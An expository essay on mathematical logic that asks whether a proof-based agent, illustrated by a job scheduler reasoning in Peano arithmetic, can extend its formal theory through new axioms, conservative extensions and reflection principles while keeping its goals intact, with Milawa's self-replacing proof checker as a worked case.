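# Can an agent enlarge its own formal language without losing hold of its goals?

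## What it means for an agent to enlarge its language

A formal language has exact rules for what counts as a sentence and what counts as a proof. An agent that reasons in one may come to need a richer one. Its axioms may leave open a question the agent has to settle, or the agent may lack a word for something. It may even learn that the things its words referred to do not exist. If the agent's goal is a sentence of the old language, such as "every job on this machine finishes", the goal has to survive the move to the new language. It may not, and the agent may be unable to know beforehand whether it will.

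Mathematical logicians have studied how theories extend one another since the 1930s, mostly without considering agents. Since about 2010, a smaller group of artificial intelligence researchers has asked how a machine could keep its goals while rewriting itself or its model of the world. The agents they study often reason by formal proof. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, grant that this is unrealistic. They defend it because formal logic is a natural tool for reasoning about the source code of an agent's future versions, and because they expect much of the analysis to have counterparts in frameworks without proofs. Demski (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, instead studies agents that maximize expected utility, and notes that Löb's theorem created serious obstacles for the proof-based work. Proof is still the cleaner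 place to start, because what an agent can and cannot prove is an exact question.

### Theories and their models

The formal language of arithmetic has a symbol 0, a stroke for "the next number", the signs +, × and =, variables, and the logical words, among them "for all" (∀) and "there is" (∃). In this language 0′′ is the number two, and ∀x (x + 0 = x) is a sentence. A theory is a formal language together with axioms that a computer can list; T will stand for any such theory. The most important one here is Peano arithmetic, or PA, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* presents as the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers ("first-order" means that the variables range over numbers only, and not over sets of numbers). A few of PA's axioms govern the stroke, addition and multiplication. The rest are instances of induction, one for each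 formula φ:

φ(0) ∧ ∀x (φ(x) → φ(x′)) → ∀x φ(x)

There are infinitely many of these, but a machine can check whether a given sentence is one of them.

A proof in T is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule of logic. For example, PA can prove that one and one make two from two axioms that amount to x + 0 = x and x + y′ = (x + y)′. Substituting 0′ for x and 0 for y in the second gives 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′. By the first, 0′ + 0 = 0′, so 0′ + 0′ = 0′′. We write T ⊢ A if T has a proof of A, and T ⊬ A if it doesn't.

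A model of a theory is a collection of objects, with a meaning for each symbol, that makes all the axioms true. The ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on are the standard model of PA. PA also has nonstandard models, which contain a copy of the ordinary numbers plus extra elements larger than all of them. We can construct one by adding a new name c to PA, along with the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. Any proof uses only finitely many of these axioms, and some ordinary number satisfies all of those, so no proof reaches a contradiction. Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that every first-order theory without a contradiction has a model. In any model of this theory, all of PA's axioms hold and c is larger than every ordinary number. PA's axioms are therefore not enough to distinguish the ordinary numbers, which they were meant to describe, from these other models.

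A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if all its theorems are true of the ordinary numbers. PA is both. A sound theory is always consistent, but a consistent theory can be unsound. The most useful example comes from Gödel's work on what theories can prove about proofs.

### Arithmetic about proofs

PA is only about numbers, but a number can stand for a string of symbols, such as a proof. Zach's *Kurt Gödel, 'Über formal unentscheidbare Sätze der Principia mathematica und verwandter Systeme'* describes the code Gödel used in 1931. Gödel wrote the successor of a number by putting f in front of it. The symbol 0 has code 1, f has code 3, "not" has 5, "or" has 7, "for all" has 9, and the two brackets have 11 and 13. Variables have larger codes. A string whose symbols have codes n₁, n₂, n₃ and so on has the number 2^n₁ · 3^n₂ · 5^n₃ · …, continuing through the primes.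 The string f0, Gödel's name for one, has the number 2³ · 3¹ = 24, and ff0 has 2³ · 3³ · 5¹ = 1080. Every number splits into primes in only one way, so factoring the number recovers the string. ⌜A⌝ stands for the code number of the sentence A.

Checking a proof is mechanical, and arithmetic can express any mechanical check. So there is an arithmetical formula Prf_T(x, y) that is true exactly when x codes a proof in T of the sentence with code y. Two further formulas follow from it:

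Prov_T(y) is ∃x Prf_T(x, y), "T proves the sentence with code y".

Con(T) is ¬Prov_T(⌜0 = 1⌝), "T is consistent".

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem concerns the last of these. Let T contain PA. If T is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency:

T ⊬ Con(T)

Löb's theorem is more general. For any sentence A:

if T ⊢ Prov_T(⌜A⌝) → A, then T ⊢ A

T proves "if T proves A, then A" only for sentences A that T also proves. PA is sound, so every sentence of the form "if PA proves A, then A" is true, but PA proves such a sentence only when it also proves A. Löb (1955) proved this result in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*. Henkin had asked in 1952 whether a sentence equivalent to its own provability is provable, and Löb showed that it is. Gödel's theorem is the case where A is 0 = 1. Since T refutes 0 = 1, "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to Con(T), so a theory that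 proved its own consistency would also prove 0 = 1.

Adding the false axiom ¬Con(PA), the claim that there is a PA-proof of 0 = 1, to PA gives an unsound theory. The course notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* ask as an exercise whether this theory is consistent. It is, because if the new axiom led to a contradiction, PA would prove Con(PA), which Gödel's theorem rules out. The theory therefore has models, though the ordinary numbers are not one of them. Each model contains an element that satisfies the formula "x codes a proof of 0 = 1". PA refutes this formula for each ordinary number separately, so the element must be one of the model's extra elements.

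### The scheduler

Take an agent, the scheduler, that manages jobs on a machine and reasons in PA. The jobs form an endless queue with numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and time runs in numbered steps. The machine, the queue and the scheduler's policy together make up one deterministic computation, so that anyone can find out how things stand at step t by running it for t steps. "Job n has finished by step t" is then a condition that a computer can check, and arithmetic can express it. (The logician Stephen Kleene used the same device. Mayr (2025), in *Introduction to Theoretical Computer Science*, gives Kleene's version as "M accepts x in y steps", for a machine M and an input x.)

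The scheduler has three goals. The store goal is that no job ever corrupts the store, the machine's shared data. The completion goal is that every job finishes. The settling goal is that the machine's record of each job, which later checks may revise, eventually stops changing for good.

| Goal | Sentence | Form | A theory containing PA never proves it falsely if it is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
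| Store | ∀n ∀t ¬Corrupts(n, t) | Π1 | consistent |
| Completion | ∀n ∃t Done(n, t) | Π2 | 1-consistent |
| Settling | ∀n ∃t ∀u (u ≥ t → Record(n, u) = Record(n, t)) | Π3 | 2-consistent |

A Π1 sentence has the form "for all x, P(x)", a Π2 sentence has the form "for all x there is a y such that P(x, y)", and a Π3 sentence has the form "for all x there is a y such that for all z, P(x, y, z)". In each case, P is a condition that a computer can check. The store goal has two "for all"s, one for n and one for t, but they count as one because a single number can code the pair.

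The forms reflect what someone watching the machine could find out. One corrupted byte refutes the store goal. Watching can't refute the completion goal, since a job still running after a million steps may finish at the next one, but it can confirm that a particular job has finished. For the settling goal, watching can neither confirm nor refute that even a single job's record settles, since a record that has been unchanged for a million steps may change again, and one that has changed a million times may be about to stop.

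A deadline would make the completion goal simpler. "Every job finishes within a thousand steps of its start" is Π1, because only a thousand steps need checking for each job. Arbital's *Arithmetical hierarchy* states the general rule that "bounded quantifiers don't count". Not every sentence can be simplified this way, because each level of the hierarchy contains problems strictly harder than those below it, as a University of Toronto handout on computability shows.

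The last column of the table depends on n-consistency, a graded notion of reliability. A theory is n-consistent if it is consistent with every true Πn sentence; for n = 0 this is plain consistency. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, note that a theory is n-consistent exactly when all its Π(n+1) theorems are true. The store goal shows why for n = 0. Suppose T proves the store goal, but job 12 corrupts the store at step 5000. Running the machine for 5000 steps is a finite calculation, and PA can prove the result of any finite calculation, so T would prove both the goal and its failure. So if a consistent theory proves the store goal, the goal is true, even if the theory is unsound.

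Consistency is not enough for the completion goal. Suppose job 7 checks the proofs of PA one by one and finishes when it finds a proof of 0 = 1, while every other job finishes after one step. The theory PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent and proves that job 7 finishes, so it proves the completion goal. But job 7 runs forever. In the models of that theory, job 7 finishes at a "step" that is not an ordinary number, so no actual run reaches it.

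### Why PA might not be enough

With a different queue, the scheduler has a good reason to use a theory stronger than PA. Suppose job n computes the Goodstein sequence of n and finishes when it reaches 0. The rule is to write n in base 2, exponents included, change every 2 to a 3 and subtract 1, then change every 3 to a 4 and subtract 1, and so on. From 3 the sequence runs 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. From 4 it begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, and it keeps growing for more steps than any physical computer could carry out. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence eventually reaches 0. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his methods went beyond PA, and in 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that this was unavoidable because PA does not prove the theorem. The completion goal for this queue is therefore true, and PA can prove of each single job that it finishes, but the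 scheduler will never prove in PA that they all do.

Even when PA can prove a theorem, the proof may be too long to use. Zach lists "speed-up" theorems among Gödel's results of the 1930s. They show that a stronger theory can shorten the proofs of theorems the weaker theory could already prove. For any computable bound fixed in advance, the saving on some theorems exceeds it. An agent with limited time has reason to care about shorter proofs even if it never wants a new theorem.

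The other motive is to model the world better. PA's sentences are about numbers, so it is an assumption outside PA that "job 7" stands for something happening on a particular machine. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) uses *ontology* to mean the states and objects from which an agent builds its model of its environment, and remarks that an agent with a fixed ontology is "not a very powerful agent".

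### Four kinds of enlargement

The scheduler can add new axioms in the old vocabulary. For example, adding Con(PA) to PA lets it prove that the job searching for a contradiction never finishes, which PA alone does not prove. The scheduler could instead add ¬Con(PA), and the grammar of the two axioms does not show that the second is the bad one.

An agent can also define new words from old ones. Let Overdue(n, t) abbreviate "job n has not finished by step t, and t is greater than 1000 × (n + 1)". Anyone can replace the word with its definition wherever it occurs, so the word only makes statements shorter and more convenient.

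Some new words, such as "true", cannot be defined in the old language. Alfred Tarski proved that if a theory is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, its language has no formula Tr(x) for which the theory proves Tr(⌜A⌝) ↔ A for every sentence A of that language. If there were such a formula, one could construct a sentence L that the theory proves equivalent to ¬Tr(⌜L⌝), and a contradiction would follow. This matters to an agent that wants to state its trust in its own theory T because, as Łełyk and Walsh point out, the claim that every theorem of T is true cannot be expressed without an extra truth predicate. Words for physical things, such as the temperature of a disk, cannot be defined in arithmetic because arithmetic is not about disks. In either case, the agent has to find axioms for the new word.

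The fourth change is more drastic, because a new ontology replaces the old one. De Blanc imagines an agent that models the world with classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by how atoms move. If the agent adopts a quantum model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the model may not contain them at all. For the scheduler, the counterpart would be a better model of the machine that has no jobs, only threads of work that split, merge and share their results. "Every job finishes" is still a sentence of the new language under the other three kinds of enlargement, but here someone has to translate it first, and there may be several translations that disagree.

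### Three tests

Each of these changes raises the same three questions about the scheduler's goals. Does the old goal keep its meaning? Is the new theory right about that goal? Does the agent have a reason, by its own standards, to make the change?

When an agent changes its ontology, the first question is the hard one. It can arise even when the sentence stating the goal stays the same. The completion goal is about the ordinary steps of an ordinary clock. Read that way, it means the same thing after the agent adds ¬Con(PA) as it did before, and the new theory is wrong about it. But an agent that understands "finishes" only through its axioms would now be reasoning about a kind of finishing that can happen after every ordinary step has passed.

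The second test is stricter for some goals than for others, as the table shows. A scheduler that cares only about the store can adopt any consistent extension of PA without being misled about its goal, but one that cares about settled records needs a 2-consistent theory.

The third test requires a reason that the agent can recognize while it still reasons in the old theory. A logician looking on can see that Con(PA) is true, but that does not help the scheduler. PA proves neither Con(PA) nor its negation, so if the scheduler accepts only proofs in PA as reasons, it has no reason to prefer the true axiom to the false one.

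Suppose the scheduler settles for a weaker assurance, a proof in PA that *if* PA is consistent, then the enlarged theory is consistent too. PA can prove this for PA + ¬Con(PA) by carrying out the argument of Gödel's second theorem. It can't prove it for PA + Con(PA), because PA + Con(PA) would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem also rules out. Under this standard, the scheduler would accept the false axiom and reject the true one. The false axiom would do no harm for the store goal, but for the completion goal it could leave the scheduler waiting on job 7.

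## Enlargements that leave every old theorem as it was

The scheduler preferred a false axiom because it required only that the enlarged theory be consistent if PA is. It could instead require that the enlarged theory prove no arithmetical sentence that PA does not prove. PA + Con(PA) and PA + ¬Con(PA) both fail this test, because each has an axiom in the language of arithmetic that PA does not prove. Logicians call an extension that passes the test *conservative*. *On a question of Krajewski's* (Pakhomov and Visser, 2017) defines a conservative extension of a theory U as one that proves everything U proves, but proves no sentence in U's language that U does not prove.

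### Defined words

The simplest conservative extensions add a word together with its definition. For the word Overdue, the new axiom is

∀n ∀t (Overdue(n, t) ↔ ¬Done(n, t) ∧ ∃k (1000 × (n + 1) + k′ = t))

The part beginning with ∃k spells out "t is greater than 1000 × (n + 1)" in PA's own symbols. PA with this axiom is an *extension by definitions*. Suppose the scheduler now uses the word to state that every job eventually stops being overdue for good:

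∀k ∃t ∀u (u ≥ t → ¬Overdue(k, u))

To eliminate the word, we put the definition in its place, with k for n and u for t. Done carelessly, this gives ∃k (1000 × (k + 1) + k′ = u), where the inner ∃k has taken over the k that stood for the job. So we first rename the definition's own k to m, a precaution that Pakhomov and Visser build into their general account of such translations. The result is

∀k ∃t ∀u (u ≥ t → ¬(¬Done(k, u) ∧ ∃m (1000 × (k + 1) + m′ = u)))

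which contains only the old vocabulary. A job that has finished by one step has finished by every later step, and a job that never finishes is overdue at every step after 1000 × (k + 1). PA can therefore prove that this sentence is equivalent to the completion goal.

We can make the same replacement in every line of a proof. The axiom defining Overdue then becomes a sentence of the form "φ if and only if φ", which can be proved by logic alone. Any induction axiom that mentions Overdue becomes another of PA's induction axioms, and each logical step remains a logical step. If the last line didn't contain Overdue, it is unchanged, so PA proves it too.

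Names for functions need more care. Suppose the scheduler introduces f(n) for "the step at which job n finishes", with the axiom ∀n Done(n, f(n)). That axiom implies the completion goal, ∀n ∃t Done(n, t), so a scheduler that adds it without first proving the goal is assuming that every job finishes. The extension is conservative only if PA could already prove the goal, which is why the usual rules let us define a function only after proving that it has exactly one value for every argument.

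### New kinds of object

Some conservative extensions add things that the old language cannot define. The theory ACA₀ (for "arithmetical comprehension axiom") has variables for sets of numbers as well as for numbers. Whenever a formula φ(x) quantifies only over numbers, an axiom provides the set of all x for which φ(x) holds. One induction axiom about sets replaces PA's infinite list:

0 ∈ X ∧ ∀x (x ∈ X → x′ ∈ X) → ∀x (x ∈ X)

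In ACA₀ the scheduler can treat the finished jobs as a single object, the set F of all n such that ∃t Done(n, t), and its completion goal becomes "F contains every number".

To show that ACA₀ is conservative over PA, we start with an arithmetical sentence A that PA does not prove. PA + ¬A is consistent, so it has a model. We extend this to a model of ACA₀ by taking as sets all the collections of its elements that arithmetical formulas define, where the formulas may name particular elements. ACA₀'s axioms about which sets exist hold because any collection defined arithmetically from these sets is itself arithmetically definable. Its induction axiom holds because PA has an induction axiom for each defining formula. The numbers are the same as before, so A is still false, and ACA₀ does not prove it.

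*The Mostowski Bridge* (Enayat 2025) traces this method to Ilse Novak and Andrzej Mostowski, who used it around 1950 for set theory. Their old theory was Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), the usual foundation for mathematics. The new one was Gödel–Bernays set theory (GB), which adds *classes*, collections that may be too large to be sets, such as the collection of all sets. ZF already proves every sentence about sets that GB proves.

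The argument from models convinces a logician, but the scheduler needs a reason that it can state in PA. *Classical Predicative Logic-Enriched Type Theories* (2009) mentions a second proof, due to Joseph Shoenfield, which supplies an algorithm for turning any contradiction in ACA₀ into a contradiction in PA. A theory weaker than PA can verify that the algorithm works. The same technique converts the proof of any arithmetical theorem, so PA proves, for every arithmetical sentence A,

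Prov_ACA₀(⌜A⌝) → Prov_PA(⌜A⌝)

Löb's theorem is no obstacle here, because the conclusion is only that PA proves A, not A itself. So before it switches, the scheduler can know that ACA₀ will never lead it to a belief about its jobs that PA would not have supported.

### The gain in length

If a conservative extension proves nothing new about the old goals, the reason for adopting it has to lie elsewhere, and usually it is the length of proofs. Even definitions can matter. If each of twenty definitions uses the preceding word twice, the last word expands into more than half a million copies of the first. (Robert Solovay found a way around this particular explosion. As Pakhomov and Daoud (2026), in *Speedups for Presburger Arithmetic and Real Closed Fields*, explain, the trick is to rewrite each definition so that the earlier word occurs in it only once.)

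In 1936 Gödel claimed, without proof, that no computable function bounds how much a stronger theory can shorten proofs. His claim was about arithmetic with sets of numbers, then sets of those sets, and so on, and he measured length in steps. Buss (1994) published the first known proof in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*. For length measured in symbols, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski have a short argument, which Pudlak (1998) reproduces in *The Lengths of Proofs*. Let B be a sentence that PA does not prove. Suppose there were a computable function f such that any theorem of PA with a proof of length n in PA + B also had a proof of length at most f(n) in PA. For any sentence A, "B or A" has a very short proof in PA + B. If PA + ¬B proves A, then PA proves "B or A", and f bounds the length of the shortest such proof. A computer could then decide whether PA + ¬B proves A by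 searching all the proofs up to that length. No computer can decide this for a consistent theory containing PA, so there is no such f.

This argument needs an axiom B that PA does not prove, so it does not apply to ACA₀. The saving there is smaller but still enormous. Pakhomov and Daoud credit Pudlak with showing that it grows like the sequence that starts at 1 and raises 2 to the previous value at each step, giving 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536, and then a number with 19,729 digits. Call the nth number in this sequence, counting from zero, tower(n). The theorems with this saving state, for each n, that no PA proof of length up to tower(n) ends in 0 = 1. PA can prove each one by checking all the proofs up to that length, but its shortest proof has length at least some fixed power of tower(n). In ACA₀ the length grows only like a polynomial in n.

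ACA₀ manages this with a formula I(k), which states that some set contains exactly the true arithmetical sentences with at most k layers of logical structure. A PA proof of length k has no line with more layers than that, so I(k) implies that no such proof ends in 0 = 1. Given the set for k, the axioms of ACA₀ provide one for k + 1. But ACA₀ cannot conclude that I(k) holds for every k, since its induction axiom applies only to sets and I(k) is not a formula that its axioms turn into a set. (If ACA₀ could draw that conclusion, it would prove Con(PA) and would not be conservative.)

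It can, however, reach large numbers quickly. Let J(x) mean "for every y, if I(y) then I(y + 2^x)". J(0) holds because I(y) implies I(y + 1). If J(x) holds, using it twice takes us from y to y + 2^x + 2^x, which is y + 2^(x+1), so J(x + 1) holds. Setting y to 0 shows that J(x) implies I(2^x), so every number we reach with J gives an exponentially larger one for I. We can build a third formula from J in the same way, and n rounds take us up n levels of the tower. Solovay's rewriting trick keeps the formulas short.

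Some conservative extensions shorten proofs much less. *Lévy-Montague reflection is Π^1_1-conservative over WKL_0* (2026) contrasts ACA₀ with a pair of weaker theories of sets of numbers, for which Jeremy Avigad showed that the speedup is at most polynomial. Proofs can also become much shorter without new vocabulary. Pakhomov and Daoud compare two lists of axioms for arithmetic with addition but no multiplication. Both lists yield the same theorems, but one has induction, while the other has, for each prime p, an axiom stating that every number leaves a remainder when divided by p. Induction gives a short proof that every number leaves a remainder on division by anything up to 2^(2^n). A proof from the second list has to use the axiom for some prime above 2^(2^n − 1), which alone takes more than 2^(2^n − 1) symbols to write out.

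### Hilbert's programme

In the 1920s David Hilbert proposed to justify all of infinitary mathematics as an enlargement of this kind. He started from finitary mathematics, the concrete calculation with numbers and strings of symbols, which he regarded as secure. He treated infinite sets as "ideal" additions, comparable to the imaginary numbers in algebra. Mathematicians could use them freely to reach finitary conclusions, provided that someone proved by finitary means that this would never lead to a false one.

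A proof of consistency would have been enough, because the general statements of finitary mathematics have the form of Π1 sentences. For those sentences, as for the store goal, consistency rules out false theorems. If finitary reasoning had shown that set theory is consistent, it would also have shown that every Π1 theorem of set theory is true.

Gödel's incompleteness theorems ruled out Hilbert's plan for the theories he cared about. Most logicians hold that PA can carry out all finitary reasoning, but PA does not prove its own consistency, let alone that of ZF. The ideal additions also have new finitary consequences. For example, ZF proves Con(PA), a Π1 sentence that PA does not prove. Hilbert's plan works only for particular pairs of theories. For instance, Shoenfield's algorithm justifies the sets of ACA₀ by finitary means, but only to someone who already accepts PA.

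### A program that replaces its own proof checker

Milawa, a theorem prover by Jared Davis, puts the same idea to work in software. Its logic is about functions written in a simple form of the programming language Lisp. As Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, describe it, everything rests on a kernel of 1,700 lines, of which the first 800 define a proof checker that accepts only proofs with every step written out. Around the checker runs a loop that processes commands to add definitions and theorems. (It admits a recursive function only with a proof that the function always terminates. Otherwise someone could define f(x) = 1 + f(x), which contradicts the theorem that no a equals 1 + a.)

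Another command, *switch*, replaces the checker. Since the checker is itself a Lisp function, the logic can express claims about it, and the loop installs a new checker only after the current one has accepted a proof of this "fidelity claim":

> For every x, if the new checker accepts x as a proof, then the original checker accepts some p as a proof of the same formula.

The second checker in the series, for example, accepts the step from "A or B" to "B or A". The original checker has no such rule, but it can derive "B or A" in three lines. The first line is "A or B", the second is the basic truth "not A or A", and the third follows from these by a rule called cut, which takes "A or B" and "not A or C" to "B or C". To justify the new rule, Davis wrote a function that builds these three lines for any A and B, and proved that the original checker always accepts its output.

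He had planned to verify all of Milawa's methods directly with the original checker, but the proofs became too large. Instead, the program replaces its checker ten times, and each new checker is powerful enough to keep the proof of the next one's fidelity manageable. The first of these proofs uses 4,188 theorems and fills 1.7 gigabytes. Davis and Myreen compare the checkers on one example theorem. Building a proof for the original checker failed after using more than 25 gigabytes of memory. The second checker took almost nine hours to check its proof, while the eleventh checked one about 300 times smaller in under three minutes. None of the replacements made any new formula provable.

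Like PA's assurance about ACA₀, the fidelity claim is about what another checker would accept, not about what is true, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent Milawa from proving it. Something still has to switch to the new checker once the current one has accepted the claim, and the loop does that simply by executing its code. *Trustworthy automated philosophy?*, a post about self-improving AI, identifies this fixed outer level as the reason Milawa can repeat the step. A fidelity proof need not establish anything about the code that will carry out the next replacement. The sixth checker's fidelity claim compares it with the original, just as the second checker's did, and neither claim is about the loop.

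If the loop could be rewritten too, an agent would have to show that the new loop will install only good checkers. That loop will install any checker with a proof of fidelity, so the agent would need to know that such proofs establish true claims, which is where Löb's theorem applies. The post calls a protected layer "very problematic" for an AI acting in the world, because it ties the AI to a single architecture.

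The protected layer also has to be correct. Davis and Myreen used a separate theorem prover, HOL4, to prove that Milawa's logic is sound and that the kernel implements it correctly. They also verified the Lisp system Milawa runs on, down to its machine code, except for a small C program that allocates memory and handles input and output. Milawa will therefore never prove "true equals false", whatever checkers a user installs. By Gödel's theorem, Milawa could not have proved this about itself, so the guarantee depends on HOL4's stronger logic.

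### When old theorems are not enough

A conservative extension of PA can still mislead the scheduler if the scheduler relies on the new vocabulary. For each job in the Goodstein queue, PA proves that the job finishes. We can add a name c for a step, with the axioms Done(0, c), Done(1, c), Done(2, c) and so on. As in the construction of nonstandard models, any proof uses only finitely many of these axioms, and PA can prove that all the jobs in those axioms have finished by some step. The extension is therefore conservative. But a Goodstein sequence never drops by more than 1 at a time, so the one starting from n needs at least n steps. No step on the actual clock is late enough for every job to have finished, and a scheduler that planned to shut the machine down at step c would never do so.

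We can exclude such cases by requiring the extension to be what Pakhomov and Visser call *model-conservative*: every model of the old theory becomes a model of the new one once we give the new words suitable meanings, without changing the old objects. Extensions by definitions meet this requirement. So does ACA₀ over PA, because the argument above showed how to add sets to any model of PA. The theory with c does not, because none of the ordinary numbers can be the meaning of c.

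The gap also appears in theories that mathematicians use. Suppose we add to GB an axiom saying that some class well-orders all sets. According to *Minimum models of second-order set theories* (2017), the resulting theory is conservative over ZF with the axiom of choice, yet some uncountable models of ZF with choice cannot be expanded to models of it. Truth predicates for PA are another example.

Even a model-conservative extension doesn't settle any question in the scheduler's old language that its old theory left open. PA does not prove that every job in the Goodstein queue finishes, so neither does ACA₀. To prove it, the scheduler has to accept an axiom with new consequences for arithmetic, and it can no longer justify the change on the grounds that PA already proves the same arithmetic theorems.

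## Adding the claim that one's own theory is sound

The obvious axiom to try is the claim that PA is sound, which is an example of what logicians call a *reflection principle*. Adding it makes the theory stronger, even though the scheduler has acted on PA's theorems all along, because by Löb's theorem PA proves "if PA proves A, then A" only when it already proves A.

### Four versions of the claim

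Let T be a theory that contains PA. The weakest version of the claim is the consistency statement, Con(T). *Local reflection*, Rfn(T), has one axiom for each sentence A:

Prov_T(⌜A⌝) → A

*Uniform reflection*, RFN(T), has one axiom for each formula φ(x):

∀x (Prov_T(⌜φ(x)⌝) → φ(x))

Between the corner brackets, x stands for a written-out number, so for x = 3 the axiom is about the sentence φ(0′′′). *Global reflection* is a single sentence, "every theorem of T is true":

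∀y (Prov_T(y) → Tr(y))

By Tarski's theorem, Tr has to be a new word with its own axioms. Łełyk and Walsh call uniform reflection a "schematic approximation" of it, because the schema covers the theorems of T one formula at a time. But arithmetic can define truth for sentences of limited complexity. For example, a Π1 sentence is true if every number passes the check it describes, and PA's language can express this. There are separate, similar definitions for Π2 sentences, Π3 sentences, and so on. So uniform reflection restricted to Πn formulas, written RFN_Πn(T), amounts to a single sentence.

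Uniform reflection implies local reflection, since a sentence is a formula in which x does not occur. Local reflection implies consistency, since its axiom for the sentence 0 = 1 is equivalent to Con(T).

For PA, neither implication can be reversed. To see that Con(PA) does not give local reflection, let A be ¬Con(PA). The local reflection axiom for A is then "if PA proves its own inconsistency, PA is inconsistent". Together with Con(PA), it implies that PA does not prove ¬Con(PA), which means that PA + Con(PA) is consistent. So PA + Rfn(PA) proves the consistency of PA + Con(PA), which PA + Con(PA) cannot prove. Kolmakov (2019), in *Local reflection, definable elements and 1-provability*, gives a proof that local reflection for PA does not imply uniform reflection.

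The weakest version is enough for some purposes. In *Axiomatic Truth Theories and Reflection Principles*, De Coster (2021) proves that Con(T) is equivalent to uniform reflection for Π1 formulas. This is because PA can itself carry out the earlier argument that a consistent theory never proves the store goal when it is false. A scheduler that adds Con(PA) can therefore prove that if PA proves the store goal, the store is safe.

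### What one step buys

The queue of Goodstein sequences shows what uniform reflection adds. The proof that every sequence reaches 0 uses *ordinals*, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. ω comes after 0, 1, 2 and so on, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2, and eventually ω·2, ω² and ω^ω. The first ordinal beyond all the towers ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω), … is ε₀. We can write each ordinal below ε₀ as a finite expression, and a computer can tell which of two such expressions stands for the larger ordinal, so PA can reason about them. The proof depends on the fact that every descending sequence of ordinals ends.

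As Rathjen (2014), in *Goodstein's theorem revisited*, explains, Goodstein's idea was to write each number in its current base and then put ω in place of the base. For the sequence that starts from 4, this gives:

| Base | Number | Written in that base | With ω for the base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 3²·2 + 3·2 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 4²·2 + 4·2 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
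| 5 | 60 | 5²·2 + 5·2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 6²·2 + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |

Changing the base doesn't affect the ordinal, and subtracting 1 lowers it. So the ordinals fall even while the numbers grow, and since they can't fall forever, the sequence must reach 0.

This proof relies on *induction up to ε₀*, which says that if a property holds of an ordinal whenever it holds of all smaller ones, then it holds of every ordinal below ε₀. PA does not prove this principle for every property. But the logician Gerhard Gentzen showed that PA proves induction up to any particular ordinal below ε₀. His method resembles the one by which ACA₀ reaches large numbers quickly. Given a property φ, let φ⁺(γ) mean "for every β, if φ holds of everything below β, then φ holds of everything below β + ω^γ". Induction for φ⁺ up to γ gives induction for φ up to ω^γ. Each round therefore raises the bound from γ to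 ω^γ, but requires induction for a more complicated formula. PA has an induction axiom for every formula, so it can carry out any fixed number of rounds. But a single proof contains only finitely many rounds, and no finite number of them reaches ε₀.

The sequence starting from a given n begins at a particular ordinal below ε₀, so PA can prove that it ends. Write G(n) for "the Goodstein sequence starting from n reaches 0". The recipe for these proofs is simple enough for PA to verify, and Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, shows that PA proves

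∀n Prov_PA(⌜G(n)⌝)

An easier way to see that PA proves each G(n) is to run the sequence until it stops. We cannot use that argument inside PA here, because it assumes that every run stops.

So PA proves each case, and proves that it can prove every case, but it does not prove ∀n G(n). One axiom of uniform reflection closes the gap:

∀n (Prov_PA(⌜G(n)⌝) → G(n))

Together the two lines imply ∀n G(n), and the scheduler has proved its completion goal.

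Local reflection would not have been enough, because Goodstein sequences take too long to end. To measure their length, logicians use a series of ever faster-growing functions. The first is F₀(x) = x + 1, and F_(α+1)(x) is the result of starting with x and applying F_α x + 1 times. This gives F₁(x) = 2x + 1 and F₂(x) = 2^(x+1)·(x + 1) − 1. When α is an ordinal with no immediate predecessor, such as ω, F_α(x) is the value of an earlier function at x, and a larger x selects a later one. Rathjen recounts that logicians established between 1952 and about 1970 that F_ε₀ eventually outgrows every function that PA can prove to have a value for every input. In 1983 E. A. Cichon used this to show that the length of the Goodstein sequence from n grows too fast for PA to prove that all the sequences end.

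Take any axiom of local reflection, "if PA proves A, then A". If PA proves A, the axiom adds nothing. If it doesn't, the axiom follows from "PA does not prove A", a true Π1 sentence. PA + Rfn(PA) therefore follows from PA and some true Π1 sentences, and Freund (2020), in *A Mathematical Commitment Without Computational Strength*, explains why such sentences never help prove that a fast-growing function always has a value. Suppose PA and a true Π1 sentence S together proved that every Goodstein job finishes. Then PA alone would prove that the following program always stops: run job n while searching for a counterexample to S, and stop when the job finishes or a counterexample is found. Since S has no counterexample, the program runs until job n finishes. PA would then prove that a function growing as fast as the Goodstein lengths always has a value, which it can't.

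Following Georg Kreisel and Azriel Lévy's 1968 study of these principles, De Coster proves that PA has exactly the same theorems as the weaker theory IΣ1 with its own uniform reflection. IΣ1 is arithmetic with induction only for formulas of the form "there is a y such that P(x, y)", where a computer can check P. To get induction for any formula φ, let ψ(x) be "if φ holds of 0, and of n+1 whenever it holds of n, then φ(x)". IΣ1 can prove ψ(x) for any given x by going from 0 to x one number at a time, and it can prove that such a proof exists for every x. Reflection then gives ∀x ψ(x), which is induction for φ.

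### Consistency, case by case

PA can also prove every case of its own consistency. Let C(n) be "n does not code a PA-proof of 0 = 1". PA proves ∀n Prov_PA(⌜C(n)⌝), although it does not prove ∀n C(n), which is Con(PA). In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) argues that PA thereby proves its own consistency in the sense Hilbert intended, which concerned actual, finite proofs. He takes any given proof, finds its most complex line, and uses a definition of truth for sentences up to that complexity to show that every line is true, so the last line is not 0 = 1. He concludes that there is no logical barrier to AI systems that verify themselves.

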